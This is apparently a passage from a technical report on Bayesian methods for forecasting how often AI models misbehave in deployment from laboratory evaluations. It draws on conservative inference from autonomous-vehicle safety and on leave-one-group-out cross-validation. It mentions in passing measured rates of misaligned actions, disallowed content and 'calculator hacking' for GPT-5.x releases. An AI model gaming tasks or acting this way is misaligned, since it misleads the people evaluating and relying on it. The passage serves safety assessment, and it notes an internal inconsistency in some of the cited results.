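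They measured how much wider their intervals were than those from HiBayES, which uses a single prior, on simulated data with a known reliability of 58.6%. With 100 to 1,000 tests per kind of task, their 90% interval ran from 54.5% to 61.0%, about 18% wider than the HiBayES interval. With ten times as many tests, their interval was only about 3% wider. Some of the other large-sample results must contain an error, because in two of the three comparisons the reported medians lie outside their own 90% intervals.

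The penalty falls this quickly because every test in HIP-LLM gives direct evidence about the quantity of interest. More laboratory tests hardly help to estimate a transfer factor. Even with unlimited laboratory data, the range of limits in the worked decision would shrink only from 16–78 to 14–75. Narrowing it further requires more pairs, or field data on the behavior itself.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

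Engineers who assess safety-critical software often have some reason to trust it, but not enough to justify a full prior. With conservative Bayesian inference, they state only the beliefs they can defend, then use whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favorable answer.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, showed what this worst prior looks like when an assessor states a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below some target ε. To support a claim that the rate is below a higher value p after n trials without a failure, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. The confidence in the claim is then

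θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues asked how many miles without a fatality would show, with 95% confidence, that driverless cars are as safe as human drivers. A standard analysis, which ignores prior knowledge, requires 275 million miles. Conservative inference requires less evidence, 69 million miles, if the assessor is already 90% sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than people. With 10% prior confidence, it requires more, 476 million miles.

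In the worked decision, suppose the developer will say only that the field rate is at most 50 per 100,000 with 90% probability. Before release, the worst-case probability that the claim is false is 10%, because all the remaining probability could lie just above 100. A normal distribution with τ = 0.8 also puts about 90% of its probability below 50, but only 1% above 100, because its shape limits how much of the rest can lie that high. Bringing the worst-case probability down to 5% takes about 1,500 uses without a case, half as many as with field data alone. If the developer had only 50% confidence in the limit of 50, it would take 5,900.

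The method is very sensitive to a single failure. Suppose the developer is also certain that the rate is at least one per million. If one failure occurs in the first 2,000 uses, the conservative confidence in the claim drops from 90% to 6%. This is because the worst-case prior puts the 90% at one per million, where such an early failure would be very unlikely, so the failure is strong evidence for a rate above 100 per 100,000. The developer can limit the drop by justifying a higher minimum. With a minimum of 5 per 100,000, the confidence would be 75%.

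Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how much more evidence a reliability claim needs when the shape of the prior is dropped. With a uniform prior, 4,602 successful operations without a failure support a 99% probability that the next 46 will also succeed. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of the failure rate. For that claim and two others that also needed 4,602 operations under the uniform prior, the conservative method required roughly 39,000 to 52,000, depending on the claim and the ranges. With some ranges, no number of later successes could support a claim after even one failure.

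A prior that is conservative for one question may not be conservative for another. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that using the wrong worst-case prior makes the result too optimistic. A developer who needs both an upper limit on the deployment misbehavior rate and its expected value has to find a separate worst-case prior for each.

*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) comes closest to a transfer model. It considers a system that has a good record in one setting and will operate in another, and an assessor who has some confidence that the second setting is no worse. In one example, the first setting is a stress test. If the test makes difficult demands more common without changing the failure rate for each kind of demand, the system should fail less often in operation than in the test.

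That argument could apply to the Challenging Prompts, but not to deployment simulation, where most of GPT-5.4's field rates for disallowed content were higher than forecast. A developer would need a weaker statement, such as 90% confidence that the field rate is at most ten times the simulated rate.

A longer failure-free record in the first setting can eventually weaken the case that a system is safe in the second. In one set of calculations, Salako and colleagues assumed 95% confidence that the system was no less safe in the second setting than in the first. Confidence in the second setting peaked after about 460 to 530 million failure-free runs in the first. Beyond that point, more failure-free runs in the first setting increased the number needed in the second, without limit. This happened because the assumptions allowed for a system that was extremely safe in the first setting but unsafe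 in the second, and the growing record made extreme safety in the first more likely. An AI developer has the same problem if it keeps adding clean laboratory tests but has no evidence about how very low laboratory misbehavior rates carry over to deployment.

Conservative methods can also handle doubtful records. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, a 2026 study of driverless-car software, there are two types of failure, and the assessor may know that two failures occurred but not how many were of each type. The method calculates the confidence for each of the three possible splits and uses the lowest. A developer could treat ambiguous grader flags the same way, but the resulting claim would be less favorable.

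### Leaving out a pair or a release

Some assumptions can be tested on pairs that already have field data. In *leave-one-group-out cross-validation*, the analyst removes all the data for one group, fits the model to the rest, and scores its forecast for the missing group. The score is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what actually happened, so a forecast loses points for missing the outcome and for being needlessly vague. For m groups, the total is

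Σ log p(yⱼ | all data except group j), for j = 1 to m

Riha, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation*, distinguish predicting observations in a new group from predicting another observation in a group the model has already seen. To test forecasts for a new behavior, a developer has to leave out a known behavior's whole pair of evaluation and deployment rates. Leaving out only a few of that behavior's field conversations would test a much easier task.

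They also found that common shortcuts for avoiding repeated fits are often unreliable. These shortcuts reweight a model fitted to all the data, including the missing group's data, which the model used to estimate that group's parameter. Averaging over the values the parameter could have taken fixes this. With 20 pairs, a developer can fit the model 20 times instead, though each forecast still needs this averaging.

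When the check is applied to the GPT-5.4 rates from Williams and colleagues, with a normal distribution of log factors, the 95% forecast ranges contain 19 of the 20 left-out factors, as expected. The 80% ranges contain the same 19, when we would expect about 16. Calculator hacking makes the ranges too wide for the other behaviors, and its own factor falls far outside its forecast range. It accounts for a third of the total log score, so the problem is visible in that score even though the 95% coverage is as expected.

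With calculator hacking excluded, forecasts are typically off by a factor of 1.69, whether the model uses a single average factor for all behaviors or separate averages for disallowed content and misaligned actions. The data therefore do not show which model would forecast a new behavior better.

Leaving out a whole release is closer to the developer's real task. If we use GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 to forecast the simulation's factors for GPT-5.2, the 95% range is 0.55 to 3.3. At least two of the nine behaviors fall outside that range: violent wrongdoing (4.0) and self-harm (3.8). Errors within a release can share a cause, in this case a change in what users asked, so leaving out one behavior at a time makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are.

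With three releases, there are only three such tests. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (2020) points out that scoring all of a group's observations together gives just one log score per group. A model that scores better in two of the three tests may have done so by chance. These comparisons also cannot test the factor for a behavior too rare to have appeared in the field data.
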